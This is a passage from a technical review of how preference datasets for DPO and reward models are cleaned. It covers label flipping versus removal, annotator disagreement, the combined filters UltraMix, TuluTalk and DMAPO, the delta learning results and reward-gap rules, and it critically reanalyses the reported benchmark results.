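The Skywork results are the main evidence for treating suspect labels as wrong. When Liu and colleagues added flipped pairs to their human-guided data, the reward model improved at all nine checkpoints, by 2 to 5.2 points. Without human guidance, adding flipped pairs lowered the score at seven of the nine. In the final version, adding flipped pairs from the discarded part of the collection raised the average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

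Differences in the accuracy of the flips could explain why these results differ from PrefCleanBench's. In Skywork's human checks, people agreed with 57 percent of the flips proposed by one older public reward model and 61 percent of those proposed by another, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Yeh and Li's committee also included a version of the second model. Both figures fall in the range of 38 to 62 percent where removal is best under the assumptions above. At the 92 percent agreement that Skywork's two new models reached together, flipping is clearly better. The range is only illustrative, and a committee of six may be more accurate than any of its members. Skywork was also training reward models, which tolerate poor responses better than DPO does.

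Flipping labels did little in a separate test by Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), reported in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models with DPO on random halves of a dataset and used each model to compute the loss on the other half. A high loss means that the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, or only slightly below it. Training on the pairs with the highest losses made Mistral-7B worse, and flipping the labels of the 40 percent with the highest losses did not prevent the decline. The dataset was small and known for its high quality, so it probably contained few wrong labels.

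On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues flipped labels that the reward model ArmoRM contradicted. In a separate run, they dropped the half of the pairs with the highest losses. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| Suspect labels flipped | 15.4 | 19.1 |
| Half with the highest losses removed | 27.1 | 24.9 |

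Removal did much better, but the two rows come from different detectors, so part of the gap may reflect which pairs each one found. Gao and colleagues think many high-loss pairs are correctly labeled but too difficult for the model. They found that a model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64 percent of the data, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81 percent. Wrong labels alone would not explain this difference, because they would be wrong for both models.

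*PLC-DPO* makes the best case for correction in DPO. It weights its three cases (correct, flipped or tied) by how a pair's margin $m$ compares with those of other recent pairs, and combines three losses:

$$-q_{\text{clean}} \log \sigma(m) \;-\; q_{\text{flip}} \log \sigma(-m) \;+\; q_{\text{tie}} \log\big(1 + e^{|m|}\big)$$

The first term trains on the label as given, and the second trains on the reversed label. The third is smallest when the margin is zero, so it discourages any strong preference. The method applies the correction only gradually and in proportion to its confidence.

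With a small Qwen model, the full method won 59.0 percent of comparisons against ordinary DPO. Without the flip option it won 51.6 percent, and without the tie option 57.6 percent. Reducing the weight of doubtful pairs without correcting them, which is closer to removing them, gave 53.4 percent. These averages cover only the four benchmarks on which the parts of the method showed the clearest effects, so they probably overstate the differences. Still, they suggest that cautious flipping can work. The method flips labels only during preference training, so SFT never trains the model to imitate the formerly rejected response.

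### Reasonable disagreement

A label can also look suspect because people want different things. An annotator may prefer a short answer while the reward model scores a long one higher, without either being wrong. If such disagreement is widespread, flipping suspect labels would also help less than it would if the labels were mistakes.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often annotators disagree, using the individual judgments behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and the full version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent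 of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

The researchers then read samples of divergent pairs and recorded the causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
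| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The table leaves out disagreements about refusals, which were common only in MultiPref. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. In another, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. The model introduced itself as a server in one response and printed a command prompt in the other, and both are fair readings of the request.

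Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as style, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75 percent of disagreements, and that random error is a poor model of them. The three researchers who coded the disagreements agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6, so the coding was partly subjective. Even so, the results make it unlikely that most dissenting labels are careless mistakes.

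Many disputed pairs had probably already been filtered out of the datasets in PrefCleanBench. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement. For Anthropic-HH, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest preference on the scale. This removes pairs that one person found nearly equal, but it doesn't remove disagreements between people. Yeh and colleagues still traced most low agreement in their sample to subjectivity or differing standards.

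Models are not good at telling a disputed label from a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favored one response about as strongly on divergent pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the committee member mentioned above, gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 when most called the pair a tie. A model's confident vote against a label is therefore weak evidence that people would reject the label too.

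LLM judges have a similar weakness. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that, on 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses, the spread of judges' scores was weakly correlated with the spread of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and uncorrelated for complexity and verbosity. Reasoning may not help. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason on tasks with checkable answers were worse at predicting how people's judgments would vary, especially where they varied most. Developers may overlook the problem because, as *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) points out, they mostly test judges on cases where people largely agree.

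Comparing several models gives a better signal. In text-classification studies, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 language models agreed with a human annotator about 89 percent of the time on texts where two other people agreed, and 66 percent where those two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with one another on the disputed texts. A split vote among models may therefore indicate a disputed pair, although the majority rule in PrefCleanBench keeps pairs with evenly split votes.

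### Whose labels a filter removes

Where people disagree, removing suspect labels can bias a dataset even though it doesn't replace one person's preference with another's, because the usual filters remove only the labels that a model contradicts. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 similar pairs with one label each, and 60 percent of annotators prefer the shorter response. The dataset then has 600 labels for short responses and 400 for long ones, and DPO would learn a probability of 0.6 that the shorter one is better. If the model favors short responses and the curator removes every label it contradicts, only the 600 remain, and DPO would push the probability toward 1. Flipping the 400 labels instead of removing them would have the same effect, since all 1,000 would then favor the shorter response.

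The preferences that filtering removes may belong to particular groups. *Whose Gold?* compares ordinary crowdworkers with screened experts in MultiPref, where two annotators from each group labeled every pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two annotators within each group agreed, but the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners in 9.2 percent of these. Some reversals would occur by chance even if the groups had identical tastes, because two people are a small sample. But each of three LLM judges agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A filter that used these judges would remove a larger share of the experts' labels than of the crowdworkers'.

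Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. Their evaluation would not detect this loss, because it relies on a reward model and an LLM judge. If their scores reflect the same preferences as the filter, a model that has learned only those preferences will score higher.

Curators can reply that a model has to answer somehow. Developers often want a consistent policy, such as declining a dangerous request even if some annotators would like an answer, and labels that contradict the policy are wrong for their purpose. With only one label per pair, keeping a disputed pair also trains the model toward the view of whichever annotator saw it. Not all disagreement is a matter of taste, since factual and other errors played a part in 14 to 24 percent of the divergent pairs, and a search can often settle those. The overall effect may also be small. In *Whose Gold?*,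 expert and crowd labels ranked the same six models in the same order, although according to the study, rankings of more models would probably change.

The critics would still let curators remove some labels. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats disagreement as a reproducible signal and trains judges to predict how preferences are distributed. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's judgment and had them predict a range of scores for each response. These models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to rank a pair that divided annotators as more disputed than a pair they agreed on. A curator could use such a model to drop disputed pairs regardless of which response was labeled better, which would avoid favoring one side. However, those reward models were trained on several judgments per pair, which few published preference datasets include.

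## Do combined filters beat single ones?

Filters that test several parts of an example should catch more faults than filters that test only one. RIP's lead over simpler filters and AIR's stepwise gains suggest that they do. But each added test also removes some good examples, often more from some subjects than others, so a stricter filter can produce a worse model.

### An audit of five preference datasets

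Before building UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues rated every pair in five public datasets. Four cover general requests: TuluDPO (272,898 pairs), UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, and ORPO (a mixture of 44,218 high-scoring pairs). The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, has about 55,000 pairs of programs in which the rejected one contains deliberately inserted bugs. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to sort the prompts by task and rate their difficulty and quality, and a public reward model, FsfairX, to score both responses in each pair.

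FsfairX matched only 70 to 80 percent of the labels in the four general datasets. It matched a larger share in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a bug makes the worse response easy to spot.

Some of the disputed labels are probably right. The reward model that UltraFeedback's developers trained was only 66 to 71 percent accurate. FsfairX is less independent than the researchers suggest, since its training data included UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO contains UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers made the HelpSteer2 labels themselves from mean ratings. The five rated attributes include verbosity and complexity, so if all five counted equally, a response could win by being longer, and FsfairX's opposite ranking would be correct.

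The judge rated 35 percent of HelpSteer2 prompts average or worse, often because they lacked context or left the user's aim unclear. In the other four datasets, it rated more than 75 percent good or excellent. Better prompts generally had higher-scoring chosen responses. The exception was Code-Preference-Pairs, where many of the worst prompts were incomplete or contradictory, but the models still produced working code by making reasonable assumptions. The trend is based on averages, so it is weak evidence about any single prompt.

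### The UltraMix recipe

The researchers used these ratings to select pairs from all five datasets:

1. Keep a pair if its prompt is good or excellent, its difficulty is above "very easy", and FsfairX scores the chosen response above the rejected one.
2. Within each general dataset, drop the quarter of pairs whose chosen responses score lowest. In Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that code doesn't dominate the mixture.
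3. If several pairs share a prompt, keep the one whose chosen response scores highest. This leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs whose labels FsfairX agrees with.
5. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with only average prompts but chosen responses above the 70th percentile in reward.

The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five source datasets. To compare the mixtures, the researchers ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B after both models had gone through the same SFT. The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, mathematics and code.

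| Preference data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The strict combined filter gained only 0.20 points over TuluDPO on Llama. Scores rose by more than 4 points on both TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but fell by an average of half a point on the other 12 benchmarks. About 90 percent of Llama's total gain came from the last two steps, when the researchers put examples back. On Qwen, the strict filter gained 0.92 points, but 63 percent of the total gain still came from the last two steps.

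Six other models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave similar results. Across all eight, the strict mixture beat TuluDPO by an average of 0.24 points but scored lower on two models, while the final mixture beat it by an average of 1.64 points. Both additions raised the average score of every model, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the gains.

It is less clear what the additions changed. The recipe describes the last two steps as adding 20,000 pairs, but the reported source shares imply that pairs were also removed. UltraFeedback fell from 15 percent of 170,000 pairs (about 25,500) to 4.4 percent of 190,000 (about 8,400), while TuluDPO's contribution grew by about 38,500 pairs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing UltraFeedback pairs with pairs from a better dataset.

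The figures for task mix are also inconsistent. In one table, information-seeking prompts make up 33.4 percent of the 187,000-pair mixture and 38.7 percent of the final one, but adding 3,000 pairs to 187,000 can raise a category's share by only about 1 percentage point. In a second table, the shares are 31.8 and 32.7 percent, which is possible but would mean that the last step hardly changed the task mix. The researchers suggest that restoring these tasks improved instruction-following and other skills with it, which is plausible but not established.

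### Single filters on the same data

Djuhera and colleagues also trained on versions of the mixture with some filters switched off. In the table below, the label filter keeps pairs whose labels match FsfairX's, and "task" means adding examples back by category.

| Filters | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (TuluDPO) | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Label | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Prompt quality | 53.29 | 58.18 |
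| Prompt quality and task | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Prompt quality and label (170,000 pairs) | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| All three (190,000 pairs) | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The researchers conclude that no single filter is enough, since each did worse than TuluDPO. However, TuluDPO is the strongest of the five source datasets. The right baseline is the unfiltered pool of all five, which the comparison omits. If that pool had scored 51, for example, the prompt filter would have improved it by more than 2 points.

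The paper doesn't report the size or task mix of the versions with fewer filters, but the scores suggest that the task mix differed. On both models, about 80 percent of the drop from TuluDPO to the label-only version came from the four mathematics and coding benchmarks. Llama's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 22.66 to 13.82. The label-only version may have had fewer mathematics problems, which could lower the score even if its labels were more accurate.

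A second experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. The researchers applied the label filter to each of the five datasets separately and compared each with its unfiltered version. Filtering raised the average score in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. With this single filter, TuluDPO alone scored 54.94 on Llama, beating the strict combined mixture, and 60.48 on Qwen, tying with it.

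This is a cleaner test because the two models in each comparison were trained on data from the same source, and the one trained on filtered data had less of it. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, the label filter also raised the averages on two groups of benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.5 points for both models tested. The gains are good evidence for removing pairs whose labels conflict with a reward model's scores, but they don't rule out that removing the same number at random would also have worked.

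With the label filter, Llama scored 54.94 on TuluDPO but 51.74 on the mixed pool. This 3.2-point difference is larger than UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO, so the choice of source data can matter more than the choice of filter.

The better evidence for combining filters comes from the four versions in the table that all use prompt quality. Without the task step, adding the label filter raised Llama's score by 0.87 points, from 53.29 to 54.16. With the task step, it raised the score by 3.18, from 52.86 to 56.04. The interaction, calculated as for AIR's rules, is

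$$56.04 - 54.16 - 52.86 + 53.29 = 2.31$$

The interaction is also positive on Qwen, at 0.96. One possible reason is that adding examples back by task also brings back wrong labels unless they are screened out. But the 170,000-pair version also lacked the lowest-reward pairs, and the datasets may have differed in size, so the interaction could have other causes.

### TuluTalk and instruction data

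Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, had earlier tried the approach on SFT data. They rated two large instruction datasets, the Tulu 3 SFT mixture (mostly single questions and answers) and SmolTalk (mostly longer conversations). They kept single-turn examples with an excellent prompt and a response with an above-median reward, and conversations with an excellent prompt and the top rating of 5. They then relaxed these standards slightly for tasks whose share had fallen. The result, TuluTalk, has 808,000 examples.

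| SFT data | Examples | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 939,000 | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk | 1,040,000 | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| Both, unfiltered | 1,979,000 | 50.74 | 35.73 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.62 | 35.89 |

TuluTalk scored highest on both models, but by small margins. On Llama it beat SmolTalk by 0.24 points, and by 0.12 after DPO on the same preference data. Comparing TuluTalk with the unfiltered merger is a more direct test of filtering, because both sets come from the same pool. Dropping 59 percent of the merger's examples gained 0.88 points on Llama and 0.16 on SmolLM2. Training on a random 808,000 examples from the merger would show how much of that gain came from the choice of examples.

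A smaller trial was less favorable. The researchers drew about 100,000 examples from each source and filtered them to 80,000. Llama scored 48.33 when trained on the filtered set. As in UltraMix, restoring lost tasks helped, with 3,000 added examples raising the score to 48.55. The unfiltered SmolTalk sample still scored higher, at 48.88, but the restored set was 17 percent smaller. The three sets ranked in the same order on SmolLM2.

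For conversations, the combined filter worked almost like a filter on the prompt rating alone, because about 90 percent of SmolTalk's conversations received the top rating for their responses. The prompt rating can also be misleading, since a user may begin vaguely and clarify the request later. In one conversation, the assistant imitated the cartoon character Johnny Bravo well, but the judge called the prompt poor, partly because the user misspelled his name.

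### Agreement among evaluators

In Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, the filter is far stricter. Their method, DMAPO, keeps a response only if several evaluators agree that it is good or that it is bad:

1. Mistral-7B-Instruct writes four responses to each of 13,559 prompts from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, or 54,236 in all.
2. Three copies of the model Qwen3-8B score each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness respectively.
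3. A fourth copy acts as a critic. It looks for flaws and subtracts up to 0.15 from all three scores.
4. A response is desirable if every score is at least 7 and undesirable if every score is at most 4. The variance of the three scores must also be below 2.5. The researchers discard all other responses.

Only 1,871 responses (3.45 percent) passed, split almost evenly between desirable and undesirable. Yao and colleagues used them to train Mistral with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. They also trained on other selections of the same size. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and IFEval measures the percentage of prompts on which a model follows instructions that a program can check.

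| Training data | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, original Mistral | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| Random responses | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| Highest helpfulness scores | 7.18 | 53.2 |
| DMAPO without the variance limit | 7.20 | 53.3 |
| DMAPO | 7.50 | 57.3 |

Each trained model's score is an average over four random seeds, with standard deviations on MT-Bench between 0.05 and 0.11. This comparison is much better than the ones for UltraMix and TuluTalk because it uses equal sizes and repeated runs. DMAPO's lead of 0.32 over the single helpfulness score is too large for differences between seeds to explain. However, the helpfulness selection was at a disadvantage because it consisted of the 1,871 highest-scoring responses, so it probably contained few bad ones for KTO to learn from. A fairer version would use equal numbers of the responses with the highest and lowest helpfulness scores.

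The gain is also hard to attribute to agreement between scores. If three whole-number scores all lie between 7 and 10, their variance exceeds 2.5 only when two are at one end and the third is at the other, as with 7, 7 and 10. The same holds for scores between 1 and 4. The variance limit should therefore remove few responses that pass the other thresholds, but dropping it raised the number kept from 1,871 to about 4,297. The paper does not explain the increase.

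The critic's effect is just as puzzling. Without it, the method kept 2,043 responses and scored 7.24, so the critic apparently added 0.26 points by removing 172 responses. If scores are whole numbers, as in the paper's examples, penalties of 0.05 and 0.15 select the same responses, since either one makes a 7 fail and lets an 8 pass. But the method scored 7.37 with the penalty limited to 0.05 and 7.50 with the usual limit. Unless the evaluators also gave fractional scores, something other than the penalty changed between these runs.

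On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DMAPO scored 7.80 on MT-Bench, slightly below the untrained baseline's 7.85 but above the other training methods, which scored 7.55 to 7.75. DMAPO also raised IFEval from 58.5 to 59.2. The Llama experiment did not test random or single-score selection, so it provides little evidence about combining filters.

Mistral's mathematics score on MT-Bench also dropped, from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness score may penalize long derivations and that the selected data may contain too little mathematics. Ordinary DPO lowered the score more, to 4.70, so the filter may not be the main cause. The filter could still exclude long derivations, though, because a low score on any one criterion keeps a response out of the desirable group.

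Changing the evaluators altered the selection more than the result. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced Qwen, the selection overlapped with the original by only 71 percent, but Mistral still scored 7.45. Many different sets of responses seem to work about equally well. The method also uses a lot of compute for its size. It took 13.8 GPU-hours, including only 0.6 for training, while DPO on 10,000 existing pairs took 2 hours in total.

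### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of combined filters should start every filter from the same pool and include a random selection from it. It should also hold three other things equal or repeat them:

- **Size.** Each filter should keep the same number of examples. A strict combined filter otherwise competes with less data, and a loss could mean either that it chose badly or that it kept too little.
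- **Task mix.** Each filter should keep the same number of examples from every category. If mathematics makes up a fifth of a pool and each filter has to keep 50,000 examples, each would choose its best 10,000 mathematics examples and its best 40,000 others.
- **Seeds.** The researchers should train on each selection several times, because one run may do better than another by luck.

Matching the task mix removes any benefit a filter gets from producing a better mix. Researchers can measure that benefit by repeating the comparison without the quotas. For UltraMix, this would show how much of the gain came from better pairs and how much from a better balance of subjects.

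The number of seeds depends on how small a difference matters. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $s$, and each selection has $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.3 points. With one run of each selection, the standard error of the difference is 0.42, so the strict UltraMix filter's lead of 0.20 on Llama could easily be chance. It would take about 18 runs of each selection for 0.20 to equal two standard errors, whereas a lead of 2 points would be clear after one run of each. If the filter relies on sampled responses or an LLM judge, some of the repetitions should also redo the selection, since new responses or ratings can change which examples pass.

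A fair comparison also requires tuning each filter equally. Djuhera and colleagues saw that their strict mixture did poorly on code, mathematics and instruction-following, changed the recipe to add examples of these tasks, and reported the improvement on the same 14 benchmarks. They did not revise the single filters in this way. Curators could avoid this advantage by tuning every filter on one set of benchmarks and reporting the results on another.

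A full factorial design for the prompt, label and task filters has eight combinations, so running each with four seeds would take 32 training runs. Djuhera and colleagues report 8 GPU-hours for training Llama on UltraMix, and at that rate the experiment would take about 256 GPU-hours.

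## Can weak responses and narrow gaps still teach a model?

DPO trains on the difference between two responses, and that difference can be useful even when neither response is worth imitating. Supporters of joint cleaning count a preference pair as unclean if both responses are poor, because they assume that a pair can be no better than the responses in it. A filter that drops every such pair may throw away good data. Curators also disagree about pairs whose responses have nearly equal scores, which some drop as noise and others prefer.

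### Pairs of weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to a weaker one. They first ran a toy experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the preferred response and two in the rejected one taught the model to write more headings, and the average rose to 81.1. With the preference labels reversed, the average was 1.1.

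The same contrast appeared with ordinary responses. The researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

Their largest experiment started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT, as AIR did. One small model generated every chosen response, and the next smaller model in its family generated every rejected one. No judge checked the labels. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

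| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu 3 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several, mostly much larger | 63.0 |

Training on the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models worked as well as training on the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the originals. The recipe also worked as well as the official preference data for another model, OLMo 2 7B.

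However, Qwen 3B is not really weaker than Tülu, the model it helped to train. Its average is slightly higher, and it scores 63.1 on MATH, compared with Tülu's 31.2. The 1.5B model is a cleaner test. It scores 66.2 on GSM8K, well below Tülu's 76.0, yet training on its responses raised Tülu's score to 79.8. Even here, about two-fifths of the total gain came from MATH, where the 1.5B model was already ahead of Tülu.

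Many of the labels may also have been wrong. GPT-4o's labels matched only 80.5 percent of them in the best dataset, but replacing them with GPT-4o's gave an average of 62.9, no better than before. A consistent average difference between chosen and rejected responses seems to matter more here than the accuracy of each label.

These results are evidence against removing pairs merely because a stronger model could have answered better. They are less informative about pairs in which both responses are harmful or false, such as the burglary example from Anthropic-HH, because a response rated 3.98 out of 5 is usually decent.

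### How good the chosen response must be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu model and concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. When they always rejected the worst response, changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when they always chose the best response and varied the rejected one.

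In those tests, improving the chosen response also widened the gap. The researchers therefore built datasets with similar gaps but chosen responses of different quality, and others with identical chosen responses but different gaps. Improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points of win rate, while widening the gap added 0.8 to 1.4. Each additional point of reward-model score raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points when it came from better quality in the chosen responses, and by 0.3 to 0.9 when it came from a wider gap.

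The rejected response can matter more when the aim is to remove a specific fault. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe scanned pages. They discarded about four-fifths of 237,260 candidate pairs but deliberately kept outputs that repeated the same text endlessly, using them as rejected responses. For one 3-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced the number of test pages with such loops from 8 to 1, out of 496. A rule that deletes any example with repeated n-grams would have removed those pairs.

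Pan and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses, which conflicts with delta learning. Yet their own formula allows it. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

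where $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the probabilities of $y$ among the chosen and the rejected responses. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, while 60 percent of the chosen responses and 40 percent of the rejected ones are correct. With $\beta = 1$, right answers get a weight of 0.7 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.05 and wrong ones 0.3 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.20. The trained model is then right 84 percent of the time, better than either set of responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratios to the tenth power, and the model is almost always right. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but the 81 headings show the same tendency to go beyond the data.

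The two studies still disagree about what to improve. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the Tülu model's own, but made little difference after that.

This threshold could explain some of AIR's results. AIR compared pairs with similar gaps. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 out of 9 produced a model 9.35 points better than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. The Tülu model's own responses averaged 6.69, so the low-scoring group mostly taught it to prefer answers below its own average.

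The threshold doesn't fully explain Pan and colleagues' results, because their win rate kept rising up to the best chosen responses. The choice of benchmark explains some of the difference. Moving from the second-worst to the best chosen response added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but an average of only 2.9 on their other four benchmarks. But even on AlpacaEval 2, Tülu scored 36.1 with the Qwen 3B pairs, almost the same as the 36.5 it scored with the best and worst of five ranked responses.

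High-quality responses don't entirely remove the need for contrast between the chosen and rejected ones. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, DPO made Tülu worse than it had been after SFT. The probabilities of both responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected responses that were much better than Tülu's usual output.

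### When the model's own responses always lose

AIR also tested where the two responses should come from. Pairing one on-policy response with one off-policy response worked best, beating off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and on-policy pairs by 2.56. In these mixed pairs, either response could be the chosen one. AIR then fixed which source supplied the chosen response.

| Pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
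|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.8 | 12.50 | 24.3 | 16.87 |
| Either source can win | 34.7 | 27.98 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| Model's own response always chosen | 27.6 | 22.01 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| Model's own response always rejected | 15.9 | 12.43 | 19.3 | 15.88 |

The average score in the last result is only about a point below the untrained model's, so the run mainly failed to produce the usual gains from DPO. He and colleagues call this a catastrophic collapse, but LiveBench was the only benchmark where the score fell clearly below its starting point.

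They suggest that a model can learn to recognize the style of one source instead of judging quality. That can't be the whole explanation, because the delta learning recipe also took every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from another, and Tülu still gained up to 6.2 points. Two models from one family may be too similar in style for the shortcut to work well.

Pan and colleagues also always used the model's own responses as the rejected ones, generating new ones from the current model throughout training while keeping the high-quality chosen responses fixed. The model did not collapse, and on UltraFeedback prompts its AlpacaEval 2 win rate reached 37.6, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the chosen responses alone.

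The conflict may be due to when the rejected responses were sampled. For small $\beta$, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ in the DPO gradient stays near one half. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over fresh samples from the model is zero. If the rejected responses are fresh samples, the updates against them therefore nearly cancel, leaving something close to SFT on the chosen ones. AIR's rejected responses came from the starting model and were selected for low scores, so the cancellation doesn't apply to them. As the model changes, training also keeps pushing down responses that it may no longer write.

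### Conflicting rules about gaps

Curators give at least four kinds of advice about the gap between two scores.

| Rule | Source of the gap | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or flip pairs with the lowest or negative gaps | Reward models rescore pairs that already have labels | Yeh and Li |
| Prefer small gaps | Best and worst of 64 responses from one model | RIP |
| Prefer gaps of 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 to 9 | Pairs of responses from a pool of 17 models | He and colleagues |
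| Require a gap of at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 | Best and worst of four responses from one model | LLM-jp-4 |

Much of the conflict arises because the reward gap means different things in two situations. An existing human label doesn't depend on the reward model, so the gap can be negative, and a low gap is a reason to doubt the label. When a curator scores many responses with the reward model and picks the best and worst, the scores determine the label, so the gap can't be negative, and it measures how much the responses differ. A curator could therefore remove human-labeled pairs with negative gaps and also prefer small gaps between the best and worst of 64 samples without contradiction.

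The gap between best and worst also depends on how many responses the curator samples. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the expected gap for $n$ independent samples is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[1 - \Phi(z)^n - (1-\Phi(z))^n\big]\,dz$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$.

| Samples per prompt | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Average position of the worst response |
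|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 below the mean |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 below |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 below |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 below |
| 64 | 4.7 | 2.3 below |
| 200 | 5.5 | 2.7 below |

The effect of a fixed gap threshold therefore depends on how many responses a pipeline samples. RIP's median gap of 0.042, from 64 samples, implies a standard deviation of about 0.009 on a typical prompt. With five samples, the same prompt would have a gap of about 0.021, so most prompts would pass RIP's cutoff without any change in their quality. The rules in RIP and LLM-jp-4 are also less opposed than they seem, because a curator has more reason to worry about extreme responses with 64 samples and about responses that hardly differ with four.

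In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of sampling more responses. They trained four Llama and Mistral models on the best and worst of 5 to 200 responses per prompt, as scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The models did not improve steadily with more samples, and three of the four eventually got worse. They then selected responses at seven positions among each prompt's 200 scores and trained on all 21 possible pairings.

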